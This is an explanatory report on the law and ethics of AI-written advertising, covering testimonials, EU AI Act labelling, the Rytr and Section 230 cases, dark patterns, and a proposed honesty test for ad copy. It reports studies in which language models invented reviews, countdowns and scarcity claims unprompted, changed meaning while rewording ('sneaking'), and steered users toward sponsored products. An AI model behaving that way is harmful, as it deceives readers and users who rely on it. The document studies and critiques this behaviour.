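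This rule defines a testimonial as any advertising message that consumers are likely to take as a customer's own opinion or experience. A model can therefore write one without using a name or quotation marks, and the knee wrap title might qualify. When the FTC issued the rule, courts could impose penalties of up to $51,744 per violation. The penalty applies only if the violator knew, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knew, that the conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it.

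The FTC's proposed rule would have covered testimonials by anyone who "does not exist". The agency narrowed it to material misrepresentations to avoid prohibiting harmless speech, including some uses of virtual influencers (computer-generated characters that promote products). An openly artificial character can still present a product, but it can't describe an experience it never had.

The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, has taken up the same problem. In MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026), the division's vice president argues that a virtual persona can't have used a product or felt its benefits. This view doesn't bind the FTC, but it is consistent with the rule. It also applies to plain text, so "I've slept so much better since" is a false testimonial if a model made it up.

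The EU directive bans false consumer reviews and endorsements outright, so an authority doesn't have to show that they affected anyone's decision. The British Act also bans fake reviews outright, and the advertising code requires advertisers to hold evidence that a testimonial is genuine, along with contact details for the person who gave it.

Invented customers still appear in ordinary advertising despite these rules. *Ulovligt på flere niveauer* (Juul, 2026) describes an investigation by the Danish fact-checking outlet TjekDet, which found established Danish companies using AI-generated people and made-up customer stories in Facebook ads. TjekDet had often seen foreign scammers do the same. The Danish Consumer Council, a consumer organisation, looked at three examples and considered all of them misleading, but no court has ruled on them.

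The companies replied that outside agencies had made and placed the ads. This probably won't help them, because the directive's ban covers a trader who commissions false endorsements as well as one who submits them.

### When an ad must disclose that AI made it

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The *provider* of an AI system, such as Meta for its Text Generation tool, must mark the output, including text, in a form that software can detect. The *deployer*, the business that decides to use the system and how, must in some cases tell people that AI produced the content. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to add the marks, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

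Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, or output that doesn't substantially alter what the user put in. Correcting the bookstore's punctuation would be exempt. Adding "high-quality" to an ad for a cheap television changes the ad's meaning, so that edit probably wouldn't be exempt.

Under the EU AI Act, most machine-written advertising copy needs no visible label. The Act's labelling duty for text covers only publications that inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude advertisements and product descriptions from this duty, provided they make no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

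Even a health claim needs no label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, so automated review isn't enough, and neither is a cursory approval, such as clicking "approve" on a supplement ad without checking it. The exception also lapses if AI changes the substance after a proper review, for example when a platform rewrites the ad.

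For images, audio and video, deployers must label *deep fakes*, which the Commission interprets broadly enough to include some product pictures.

| What the ad contains | Visible label in the EU | Visible label in New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-written text about price or features | No | No |
| Machine-written text with a health, safety or sustainability claim | Probably, unless a person has properly reviewed it | No |
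| A real car in front of a generated landscape | No, if the picture doesn't mislead about the car | No |
| A generated picture that makes the product look better than it is | Yes | No |
| A realistic synthetic influencer testing the product | Yes | Yes, if the advertiser knows the figure is synthetic |

In June 2026 the trade association EuroCommerce, whose members include Amazon, H&M and Ikea, asked the EU to exempt AI-generated ads that aren't meant to mislead from its transparency rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI-Generated Ads Should Be Exempt From EU Transparency Rules, Retail Association Says* (2026). Its examples were a sofa shown in a generated living room and product pictures enhanced for presentation. It argued that retailers would otherwise have to label so much content that the labels would lose their value to consumers.

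The final guidelines, published a month later, don't require labels for most generated backgrounds, so the living room probably doesn't need one. However, the European Commission rejected intention as the test, so a picture that makes the sofa look better than the real one needs a label whatever the retailer intended. This seems sensible, because the buyer is likely to be disappointed only if the picture flatters the sofa itself. The retailers' worry about too many labels still has some merit, because the book experiment found no clear effect from a label and a warning together.

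New York's narrower law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), requires a business that creates an ad to conspicuously disclose any *synthetic performer*, a generated figure that seems to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as a real one. The duty applies only if the business has actual knowledge that the ad contains one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law doesn't cover audio ads, and text alone has no visual performer to disclose. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) explains that the law took effect on June 9, 2026, and applies even to an ad that misleads nobody.

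Few advertisers seem to mention AI in their copy. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a scan of 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram ads. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, flagged 3,379 of them as made or altered with AI and found that the accompanying text mentioned AI in two cases. This doesn't show that the other advertisers broke the law, because detection software makes mistakes, many of the ads may have needed no label, and Resemble couldn't establish where most of them had run.

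### Advertisers and their agencies

In all three jurisdictions, the advertiser is primarily responsible for a misleading ad. Agencies can be liable too. The FTC's substantiation requirement explicitly covers them, and the EU directive defines a trader to include anyone acting on a trader's behalf.

The AI Act assigns the duty to label differently. A company that commissions an ad without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer, so it doesn't have that duty. The Danish companies' explanation might therefore succeed against a complaint about missing labels but fail against one about invented customers. A platform that only carries the ad isn't a deployer either, but one that also supplies the AI tool under its own name is a provider.

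Contracts can shift the cost of a bad ad, but they don't bind regulators. For example, Meta can rely on its terms about AI edits in a dispute with an advertiser, but not against the FTC, which isn't a party to them.

In the United States, a business that loses sales to a competitor's false ad can also sue under a federal law called the Lanham Act. The business generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, whereas the FTC can act just because the advertiser lacks evidence for it.

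### Rytr and the liability of tool makers

Rytr sells subscriptions to an AI writing assistant, which in 2024 had a feature for generating reviews and testimonials. The FTC published a complaint against the company that September. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC majority argued that the tool wrote genuine-sounding reviews from minimal input, that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, and that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people deceive customers.

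The complaint charged Rytr with giving others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, and with unfairly offering a service that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. In American law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh.

Rytr settled, and the order of December 16, 2024, banned it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

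A year later the dissenters' view prevailed. Ferguson had become chairman, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had required the agency to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) dates the reversal to December 22, 2025. Rytr consented to it. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the complaint had never described a violation. It lists three situations in which someone who supplies a tool or material can be liable for another's deception, and finds that none applied:

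- **The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material.** The complaint didn't allege that Rytr had created any itself, or that any customer had actually used a false review.
- **The product is inherently deceptive.** Rytr's tool could also write a first draft for a real customer to edit.
- **The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive.** Records of heavy use didn't show that Rytr knew of any deception, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

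On the unfairness charge, the FTC found that the complaint did not adequately allege injury, and thought the complaint had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence. It repeated Ferguson's objection that, under the same theory, the makers of pencils, paper and word processors would be equally at fault.

The pencil comparison is weak because a pencil doesn't supply the content. If a user types a few words and gets back a detailed review, some of the details must have come from the model rather than anyone's experience. But the 2024 majority banned a whole feature without pointing to a single published fake review. It could have made a stronger case by tracing some of the generated reviews to a shopping site and checking whether their supposed writers had bought anything.

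The reversal helps tool makers in the short run, but all three situations remain grounds for liability. The first could apply more readily to an advertising model than it did to Rytr, because a provider that delivers finished sales copy to sellers is supplying marketing material, some of which may contain invented facts. The third depends on what the provider knows, so a provider that keeps writing for a seller after many complaints about that seller's false claims would have a weak defense.

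Results from a before-and-after test might also count against a provider, even though they describe the model in general, not what a particular customer will do with it. Unfortunately, this risk gives providers a reason not to test.

A future Commission could also return to the 2024 view. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects the reversal to reduce some immediate risk but add to long-term uncertainty. The reversal has no effect abroad. A company like Rytr could still face a case in Britain, where the ban on fake reviews extends to anyone who offers traders a service that produces or facilitates them.

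### Whether Section 230 protects a platform that helped write the ad

American platforms may also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It generally protects Facebook when an advertiser writes and uploads a false ad. It doesn't cover information that the service itself provides, which includes any information the service is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing.

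To decide whether Section 230 protects an online service, courts usually ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. That test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a site that required people looking for housing to answer discriminatory questions. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court similarly held that Section 230 didn't protect LeadClick, which ran a network of marketers. Some of the marketers promoted weight-loss products on fake news sites, and LeadClick's staff had told some of them how to edit their pages.

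In the television example, the platform's model added "unbeatable" and "high-quality" to the seller's text. If those words mislead, Section 230 probably wouldn't protect the platform, because its model wrote them. The platform would argue that the seller asked for the rewrite, saw it and chose to publish it. This argument is weaker when the AI edits an ad without asking for approval. The platform's position is strongest when the seller supplied the false fact, such as "half price", and the model only reworded the sentence around it.

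In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, over scam ads on Facebook that used his likeness. Meta invoked Section 230, but the judge said the case couldn't be dismissed at that stage because whether Meta's advertising tools had contributed to the ads' content was a disputed question of fact. The ruling didn't find Meta liable. Even a platform that loses Section 230's protection is liable only if it has broken a law such as Section 5.

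The EU draws a similar line. Its Digital Services Act protects a service that stores other people's content from liability for that content, if it removes illegal content once it knows about it. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice interpreted an earlier version of this rule and held that a marketplace can't claim the protection for offers if it has helped to optimise their presentation or promote them. Rewriting an ad so that more people click on it looks very much like that kind of help.

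## Recognising copy that pressures without stating a falsehood

An ad can have evidence for every claim in it and still push people into buying something they otherwise wouldn't. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term *dark pattern* in 2010 for website tricks that make people buy or sign up for things they didn't mean to. Researchers now use it for any design or wording that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Many dark patterns are visual, such as a "decline" button in faint grey, and a model that only writes copy can't control those, but others consist entirely of words.

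*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines dark patterns more narrowly, as interfaces whose designers *knowingly* confuse or manipulate people. That definition would exclude a false deadline that a model adds without anyone noticing. The deadline still hurries the reader, so the broader definition is more useful for machine-written copy.

### The same line, honest and dishonest

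Suppose the bookstore uses these lines in its ads and on the pages they link to.

| Kind of pressure | Honest version | Dishonest version | The fact that separates them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | "20% off until Sunday", and the price goes back up on Monday | "20% off until Sunday", and the discount starts again on Monday | Whether the offer really ends |
| Scarcity | "Only 3 signed copies left", taken from the stock count | "Only 3 signed copies left", with 200 more in the storeroom | How many copies the shop has |
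| Social proof | "212 people bought this last month", taken from the order records | "212 people bought this last month", with an invented number | How many people ordered it |
| Shaming a refusal | "No thanks" | "No thanks, I hate saving money" | Whether the reader can refuse without insulting themselves |
| Hidden conditions | "First book free, then $15 a month until you cancel" | "Get your first book free" | Whether the reader learns of the monthly charge before agreeing to it |
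| Emotional appeal to a vulnerable reader | "Is your child finding reading hard? These stories use short, common words." | "Is your child finding reading hard? Don't be the parent who waited." | Whether waiting would do the child any harm |

In the first three rows, the honest and dishonest versions use exactly the same words, so neither a person nor a model can tell them apart without the shop's prices, stock and orders. The dishonest versions make false claims about the shop, not the book.

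The last three rows are harder to recognise, because the dishonest versions needn't contain a false statement. For example, the first book really is free, and the line about the parent who waited makes no claim that anyone could check.

### How often shops use these lines

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues built a program that visited 53,180 product pages on 11,286 English-language shopping sites, added products to the cart, proceeded towards checkout and saved the text along the way. Software grouped the text into 10,277 clusters of similar messages, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the sites visited.

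For some types, the researchers also tested whether the message was true. They returned to the sites every four hours for five days and counted a timer as deceptive if the offer outlasted it.

| Type of message | Found | Shown to be deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low stock ("Only 3 left") | 632 | 17 |
| Countdown timer | 393 | 157 |
| Other customers' activity ("35 people added this item to cart") | 313 | 29 |
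| Shaming a refusal | 169 | No claim to test |
| Sale ending "soon", with no date | 88 | Not tested |

Two in five timers were deceptive. The counts of 17 deceptive stock messages and 29 deceptive activity messages are minimums, because the researchers set aside any stock figure that didn't change between visits and couldn't check activity messages that a site generated on its own servers. The other 615 stock messages may be true or false. Of the 17 deceptive stock messages, 16 counted down on a fixed schedule and one used a random number generator.

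Software produced false urgency well before language models could. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns, and two of them openly advertised features for deceptive messages.

The overall 11% is also a minimum, because the program read only text on product, cart and checkout pages. The figure is old and doesn't describe ads.

### Whether the pressure works

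Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns on nearly 2,000 adults, chosen to resemble the American online population. They offered participants an identity-theft protection service with a monthly charge after a free period. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, though the researchers never charged them.

A control group could accept or decline. In the mild version, the first screen recommended accepting and offered only "other options" as the alternative. People who kept refusing had to pick a reason, and some reasons were unflattering. The aggressive version added several unskippable screens about identity theft and a confusingly worded final question. In the control group, 11.3% accepted the service, compared with 25.8% in the mild version and 41.9% in the aggressive one.

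The mild version may be more useful to a dishonest seller because it more than doubled sign-ups and, as the University of Chicago Law School reports, was less likely to make people angry. A company that monitors complaints might never notice a problem.

A second experiment tested the patterns separately. Playing down the terms in small print roughly doubled acceptance. Social proof and shaming raised acceptance less, and a limited-time message had no detectable effect. Scarcity appeals also did no better than chance in the ad-preference experiment by Meguellati and colleagues. On this evidence, a missing condition does more harm than a countdown timer, the best-known dark pattern.

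These numbers shouldn't be applied to advertising, because someone who dislikes an ad can scroll past it. In the study, the researchers controlled every screen between the offer and the refusal, and participants had to get through those screens to finish a paid survey.

### What language models add without being asked

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, asked 20 people to build pages for an invented shoe shop with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. Participants first requested a product overview or a checkout page, then asked for changes in neutral language, such as "we need to get more people to buy our product." All 20 sites contained at least one deceptive pattern, with an average of five. The patterns included limited-time offers, timers and fake customer reviews. ChatGPT gave only one disclaimer in the whole study, and only four participants expressed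 concern about what it had made.

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) at the University of California San Diego tested whether asking models for more sales or sign-ups leads to more deceptive designs, even when nobody asks for deception. They had four models from 2025 generate 1,080 parts of shop pages, such as shopping carts and search panels. When the instructions did not mention anyone's interests, 52.5% of the parts contained at least one deceptive design. With business goals such as "maximize conversion rate", the figure was 68.3%. With instructions to be clear and helpful to users, it was 46.7%, which was not significantly different from 52.5%.

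The increase with business goals is more convincing than the 52.5%, because the researchers defined deception broadly. They counted 226 uses of colour to encourage action, such as a bright red button that the model's output described as creating urgency, though many honest shops use red buttons too. They also counted all 72 banners announcing current deals as deceptive, but the models had no facts about any deals and were told not to use placeholder text, so they had to invent offers.

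Only 149 of the 1,061 deceptive elements were what Chen and colleagues call social engineering, a category that includes most of the wording in the bookstore table. The most common of these were messages that discouraged people from cancelling a membership by dwelling on what they would lose. With business goals, the pages had 31 more cases of social engineering and 175 more of visual steering.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely on visual steering more than human designers do, because it made up 63.2% of the models' deceptive elements but only 5.6% of those that Mathur and colleagues found by crawling websites. But the crawl searched only text and would have missed nearly all visual steering, so the comparison can't show that people use it less.

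*DarkBench* is the best-known test in this area, though it measures how chatbots treat their own users more than how they write advertising. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 chatbot models and had other models judge the replies. The prompts were meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour, such as favouring the developer's products or pretending to be the user's friend. On average, the models showed the targeted behaviour in 48% of replies, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

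One of the six categories, *sneaking*, does apply to copywriting. Kran and colleagues define it as changing a text's meaning while summarising or rewording it, and they found it in 79% of replies. Advertisers ask Text Generation to reword text, and the television ad gained "high-quality" this way. Kran and colleagues used adversarial prompts, so ordinary requests should produce less sneaking.

All these models are old, and no one seems to have repeated the shop-page studies on models from late 2026. In June 2026, Lin published a plan to audit 600 designs from newer tools such as Cursor and v0, in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, but has not yet published results.

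The nearest recent evidence comes from chat assistants. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in situations where the company's interest conflicted with the user's. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product costing almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of cases, and GPT 5.1 disrupted a purchase by bringing up sponsored options in 94%. These results suggest that the problem persists in newer models, but they don't show how often it occurs in advertising copy.

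### Why response data reward pressure

Suppose the bookstore's plain ad leads to 100 purchases in the first week and 30 in the second, while a version with a deadline leads to 120 and then 12, because some people who would have bought later now buy at once. The deadline version has 20% more purchases after one week, but only 132 to 130 after two. A model trained on first-week purchases learns that deadlines increase sales, even though this one mostly made people buy sooner by giving them less time to think.

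The reward model may also learn to score "only 3 left" highly from shops that really had three left, since their customers had good reason to hurry. The writing model can then use the phrase for a shop with plenty of stock.

Leaving out the $15 monthly charge raises clicks, as leaving out the television's price does. People who join by mistake count as conversions unless they cancel or demand refunds within the period the developer measures.

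Training a model on readers' responses does not always teach it to pressure them. If readers distrust countdowns, as some of the experiments suggest, the model will learn to avoid countdowns, but only to the extent that they fail to sell. It may then shame readers or omit information instead.

### Why a fact-checker misses it

A product record normally contains lasting facts, such as material, size and test results. Stock levels and order counts change by the hour, so a checker may find nothing about them in the record. A checker may also correctly approve "20% off until Sunday" on Friday for an ad that is still running on Tuesday.

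A checker that lists the claims in a text and compares each with the record also misses omissions, because they give it nothing to list. It would find one supported claim in "Get your first book free" and no claims in "Don't be the parent who waited", so an ad made entirely of lines like these would receive a perfect score for accuracy.

Stricter fact-checking could even make pressure more common if developers train against the checker, as the booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues suggests.

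### Readers who are easier to pressure

In Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment, less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild dark patterns than well-educated ones. Circumstances also matter, since a reader who usually resists the pressure of a countdown may give in to it just after losing a job or a parent.

An advertiser can request copy for "people struggling with debt", and the model may then write about shame or fear because those themes fit the description. Copy can also put pressure on such people when the advertiser hasn't asked to target them. If a frightening line draws most of its clicks from anxious people, a delivery system optimised for clicks may show it to more of them, while the advertiser sees only that the ad is doing well.

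### What the law bans

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists certain practices as unfair in all circumstances. The blacklist includes fake reviews, falsely claiming to be closing down, exaggerating the danger to a family that doesn't buy, and urging children directly to buy something. It also includes falsely stating that a product or offer will be available only for a very limited time, in order to get an immediate decision. False information about a product's availability can break the directive's general ban on misleading actions as well.

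Most entries that concern wording ban only false statements. One exception bans telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy, even if it's true. A model asked to help a struggling bookstore could easily write such a line.

The directive also prohibits aggressive practices, including harassment and undue influence. Authorities must consider whether a trader exploited a misfortune it knew was affecting the consumer and that was grave enough to impair their judgement. This test fits a salesman visiting a widow better than an automated ad, because the advertiser may not know that the delivery system has shown the ad to people in mourning.

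Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. It doesn't apply to an ordinary shop's own website, and it excludes practices already covered by the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law. Since the directive covers most dealings between businesses and consumers, Article 25 adds little to the rules on advertising copy.

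On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a wider ban on manipulative interfaces as part of the Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would extend the ban to every trader with an online interface, and a new part of the blacklist would name specific designs. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the banned practices would include false claims that a product is almost sold out. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

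The proposal would also recognise that a grave misfortune or circumstance can make anyone vulnerable, whereas the present test refers to infirmity, age and credulity. However, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposal omits it. Its proposed limits on targeting cover only minors and sensitive data such as health information.

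Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the Commission's power to add new digital practices to the blacklist, but think it should be able to update the whole list. That would help with copy, since a pressuring sentence has much the same effect in a feed, an email or a printed leaflet. It's unclear whether a sentence in an ad on somebody else's platform is part of the advertiser's "interface". The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law's text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

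The United States has no comparable blacklist. The FTC treats a false deadline as ordinary deception, and under its pricing guides, sellers should not call an offer "limited" unless it is. Hiding subscription terms can also violate the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, to get informed consent, and to provide a simple way to cancel.

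The FTC sued Amazon under that law and Section 5, accusing it of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million people had been affected. The settlement also requires Amazon to give customers a clear button to decline Prime, which can no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping."

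The settlement doesn't affect most emotional pressure in ads. If an ad creates no false impression and hides no charge, the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, and it's hard to prove substantial injury from one manipulative sentence about a $15 book.

### Ordinary salesmanship and where to draw the line

Sellers can fairly reply that urgency and emotion are a normal, lawful part of their trade. If a sale ends on Sunday, customers want to know. Customers gain nothing if they miss the last signed copy because the shop worried that mentioning it would pressure them. Smoke alarm ads appeal to fear, as they should, because fires kill people.

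Mathur and colleagues counted every low-stock message they found as a dark pattern, whether or not the stock was low. A model trained to avoid everything on their list would withhold useful information, such as the fact that an item is almost sold out.

A more defensible test is whether the pressure would still work if readers knew what the advertiser knows. Readers still have a reason to hurry if they learn that the price really rises on Monday, but not if they learn that the discount will start again. The smoke alarm ad passes because the danger is real and the alarm reduces it. "Get your first book free" fails once the reader knows about the monthly charge. "Don't be the parent who waited" also fails if waiting a week makes no difference to the child.

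Asking whether a reader who knew the facts would still have reason to hurry also helps with some cases that a check for literal truth would get wrong. A shop that holds a sale every weekend can truthfully write "20% off until Sunday", but a reader who knew the pattern would feel no need to hurry. A publisher that prints only 500 copies has created the shortage on purpose, but a reader who wants one still has to be quick.

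Shaming needs a separate rule because it doesn't depend on withholding information from the reader. An option such as "No thanks, I hate saving money" works by making refusal unpleasant, so the remedy is to word the refusal as plainly as the acceptance.

Copy aimed at vulnerable readers is the hardest to judge. A funeral director has good reason to advertise to people who have just lost someone, and they may be grateful for clear prices. Telling them that a loving family wouldn't choose the cheapest coffin exploits their grief, even if nothing in the ad is false. Developers will probably need people to judge copy that falls between these two examples.

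## Writing an honesty requirement that a model can be held to

Models that write borderline copy and people who judge it both need a written standard. The everyday rule that you shouldn't say what you believe is false doesn't fit advertising well, because a model writing an ad speaks for someone else. If it writes "We've baked our own bread since 1962", readers won't take this as the model's own claim, but they can still be misled about the bread. A rule that covers only the model's own claims doesn't protect them.

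### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 edition (*Model Spec*, 2025), the rule headed "Do not lie" tells models not to mislead "the user, developer, or third parties". The reader of an ad is a third party, so the rule protects them by default. But OpenAI defines lying by omission as withholding something that would materially change the *user's* understanding. If the user is an advertiser who already knows about a monthly charge, leaving it out of the ad doesn't count as lying by omission on a strict reading.

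Explicit instructions can also override the rule, although hints can't. A request for livelier copy doesn't allow the model to invent a price comparison, but an order to claim the lowest price in town might. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a chatbot to deny knowing which model it runs on. OpenAI says the model should comply "without trying to police the truth", and that using its output to mislead others may violate OpenAI's usage policies. Those policies are rules for customers, so OpenAI can enforce them only if it discovers the misuse.

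OpenAI has since revised the document and published the current edition on October 29, 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new edition's five values include honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, which again mostly concerns the model's own statements. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new edition with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) notes that users can still explicitly override principles at the level where "Do not lie" stood in 2025.

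Other parts of the new edition may do more for an ad's reader. Care, one of the five values, includes attending to the people affected and following relevant professional norms. The rules that nobody can override now place more emphasis on preventing violations of the law, and deceptive ads are often illegal. Mowshowitz also quotes a passage saying that models should consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences", without making the user's decision for them. A copywriting model could follow it by warning a seller that a line has no supporting evidence.

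Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Its honesty standard rules out even white lies and technically true statements meant to mislead, but it covers only Claude's "sincere assertions", which don't include persuasive writing that a user has requested. Whether Claude should help with a misleading ad depends mainly on the potential harm, weighed against the benefits of helping. The constitution also lists not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf among the standards of a good professional.

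Suppose a seller types "Write that our app cures insomnia." The explicit instruction could override the default against lying in OpenAI's 2025 rule, and the rule against lying in Anthropic's constitution wouldn't apply. Either way, the reader would depend on rules about harm, law and professional conduct. These may well be enough here, because the false claim could keep someone from seeing a doctor. They give much less guidance about an invented claim such as "high-quality" in a television ad. Each such exaggeration does little harm, but a model can write millions of them.

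Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a report on the new edition, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The developer of a copywriting tool therefore needs a checkable requirement that applies to the ad itself, whoever is speaking in it.

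### A specification for one advertisement

The specification below uses these terms:

- y is the copy, together with anything the reader sees alongside it, such as a picture or button.
- E is the product record, the file of verified facts and evidence.
- A is the audience.
- C(y, A) is the set of objective claims that a reasonable member of the audience would take the copy to make, whether it states or only implies them. Puffery isn't in this set.
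- B(y, A) is the set of material beliefs about the offer that the same reader would hold after reading the copy. It includes assumptions that the copy didn't create but left standing.

The copy passes if both of these conditions hold:

**Support:** for every claim c in C(y, A), E supports c.

**No misleading omission:** for every belief b in B(y, A), E does not contradict b.

The conditions differ because no ad could prove everything its readers assume. Someone who sees an ad for a phone app will assume that the app needs only an ordinary phone. The seller doesn't need to say so if it's true, but has to correct the assumption if the app also needs a $200 wristband.

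The record supports a claim if a person who accepted the record as accurate would have good reason to believe the claim at its full strength. A test on adults doesn't support a claim about children, and last year's price survey doesn't support a claim of "the lowest price" today. A claim fails if the record contains nothing about it.

A seller can get around the omission condition by leaving facts out of the record. If the monthly charge isn't in the record, the checker has nothing that contradicts the belief that the app is free. Developers therefore have to require certain facts in every record, whether or not they help to sell the product: the full price, renewal terms, any equipment the buyer needs, known limitations, and tests that went badly.

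### Eight lines for a sleep app

Suppose a small company sells an app called Noctary, which tracks sleep. The product and its record are invented.

1. The app uses the phone's microphone and motion sensor to estimate when the user was asleep, and shows a chart each morning.
2. It is free for 14 days, then costs $6 a month until the user cancels.
3. A sleep laboratory tested it on 60 adults for one night each. For 51 of them (85%), the app's estimate of total sleep was within 30 minutes of the laboratory's measurement.
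4. The company invited 5,000 subscribers to take a survey after four weeks of use. Of the 400 who answered, 248 (62%) said they felt more rested. There was no comparison group.
5. A subscriber named Priya wrote, "I look at my chart before I've even had coffee." The company has her contact details and permission to quote her.
6. Anyone who joins by December 31 pays $4 a month for the first year. The number of places is unlimited.

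| Line of copy | Kind | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Get a chart of your night every morning." | Plain fact | Pass | Fact 1 supports it. |
| "85% accurate." | Number | Fail | In fact 3, 85% is the share of people for whom the app came within 30 minutes. Readers may think that the app is right about 85% of the night. |
| "More accurate than other sleep apps." | Comparison | Fail | The laboratory tested no other app. |
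| "I look at my chart before I've even had coffee." (Priya, subscriber) | Testimonial | Pass | Fact 5 shows that she exists and wrote this, and she describes only her own habit. |
| "Helps you sleep better." | Health claim | Fail | Fact 4 can't show that the app made anyone feel more rested. |
| "Only 50 places left at $4 a month." | Scarcity | Fail | Fact 6 contradicts it. |
| "Tested in a sleep laboratory. Wake up rested." | Implied claim | Fail | Many readers will conclude that the laboratory found people slept better. It tested only how well the app measures sleep. |
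| "The loveliest way to end the day." | Puffery | Pass | No reasonable reader would take it as a factual claim. |

Some of the failed lines have honest versions. "Within 30 minutes of a sleep lab's measurement for 51 of 60 people tested" would pass, and so would "$4 a month for your first year, then $6, if you join by December 31". The comparison can't be made honestly until somebody tests the other apps.

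The health claim is harder to fix. The company could quote its survey exactly, but many readers would still conclude that the app had improved people's sleep. The survey also can't show how many subscribers felt more rested. If none of the 4,600 who didn't answer felt more rested, the share of subscribers who did would be about 5% instead of 62%.

A genuine customer quotation can also fail the honesty requirement. If Priya had written that Noctary cured her insomnia, quoting her would fail it, because readers would take the line as evidence that the app treats insomnia.

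A checker also has to judge the whole ad. An ad made from the three passing lines is fine, because a reader who sees no price won't assume the app is free. Adding a button marked "Get it free" would make the ad fail, since many readers would believe the app costs nothing. The wording "Free for 14 days, then $6 a month" would fix the problem.

### What existing benchmarks would miss

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts misleading output by how it misleads. *Fabrication* is producing false content, *omission* is failing to provide relevant true information, and *pragmatic distortion* is misleading people with technically true statements, through framing, selective emphasis or implication. It defines deception by its effect, as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, so the definition doesn't depend on whether the model intended to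 deceive.

In the Noctary examples, the invented comparison and the 50 places are fabrications. The "Get it free" button misleads by omission, and the laboratory line is pragmatic distortion. "85% accurate" is probably distortion too, since the figure is real but the copy leaves out what it measured.

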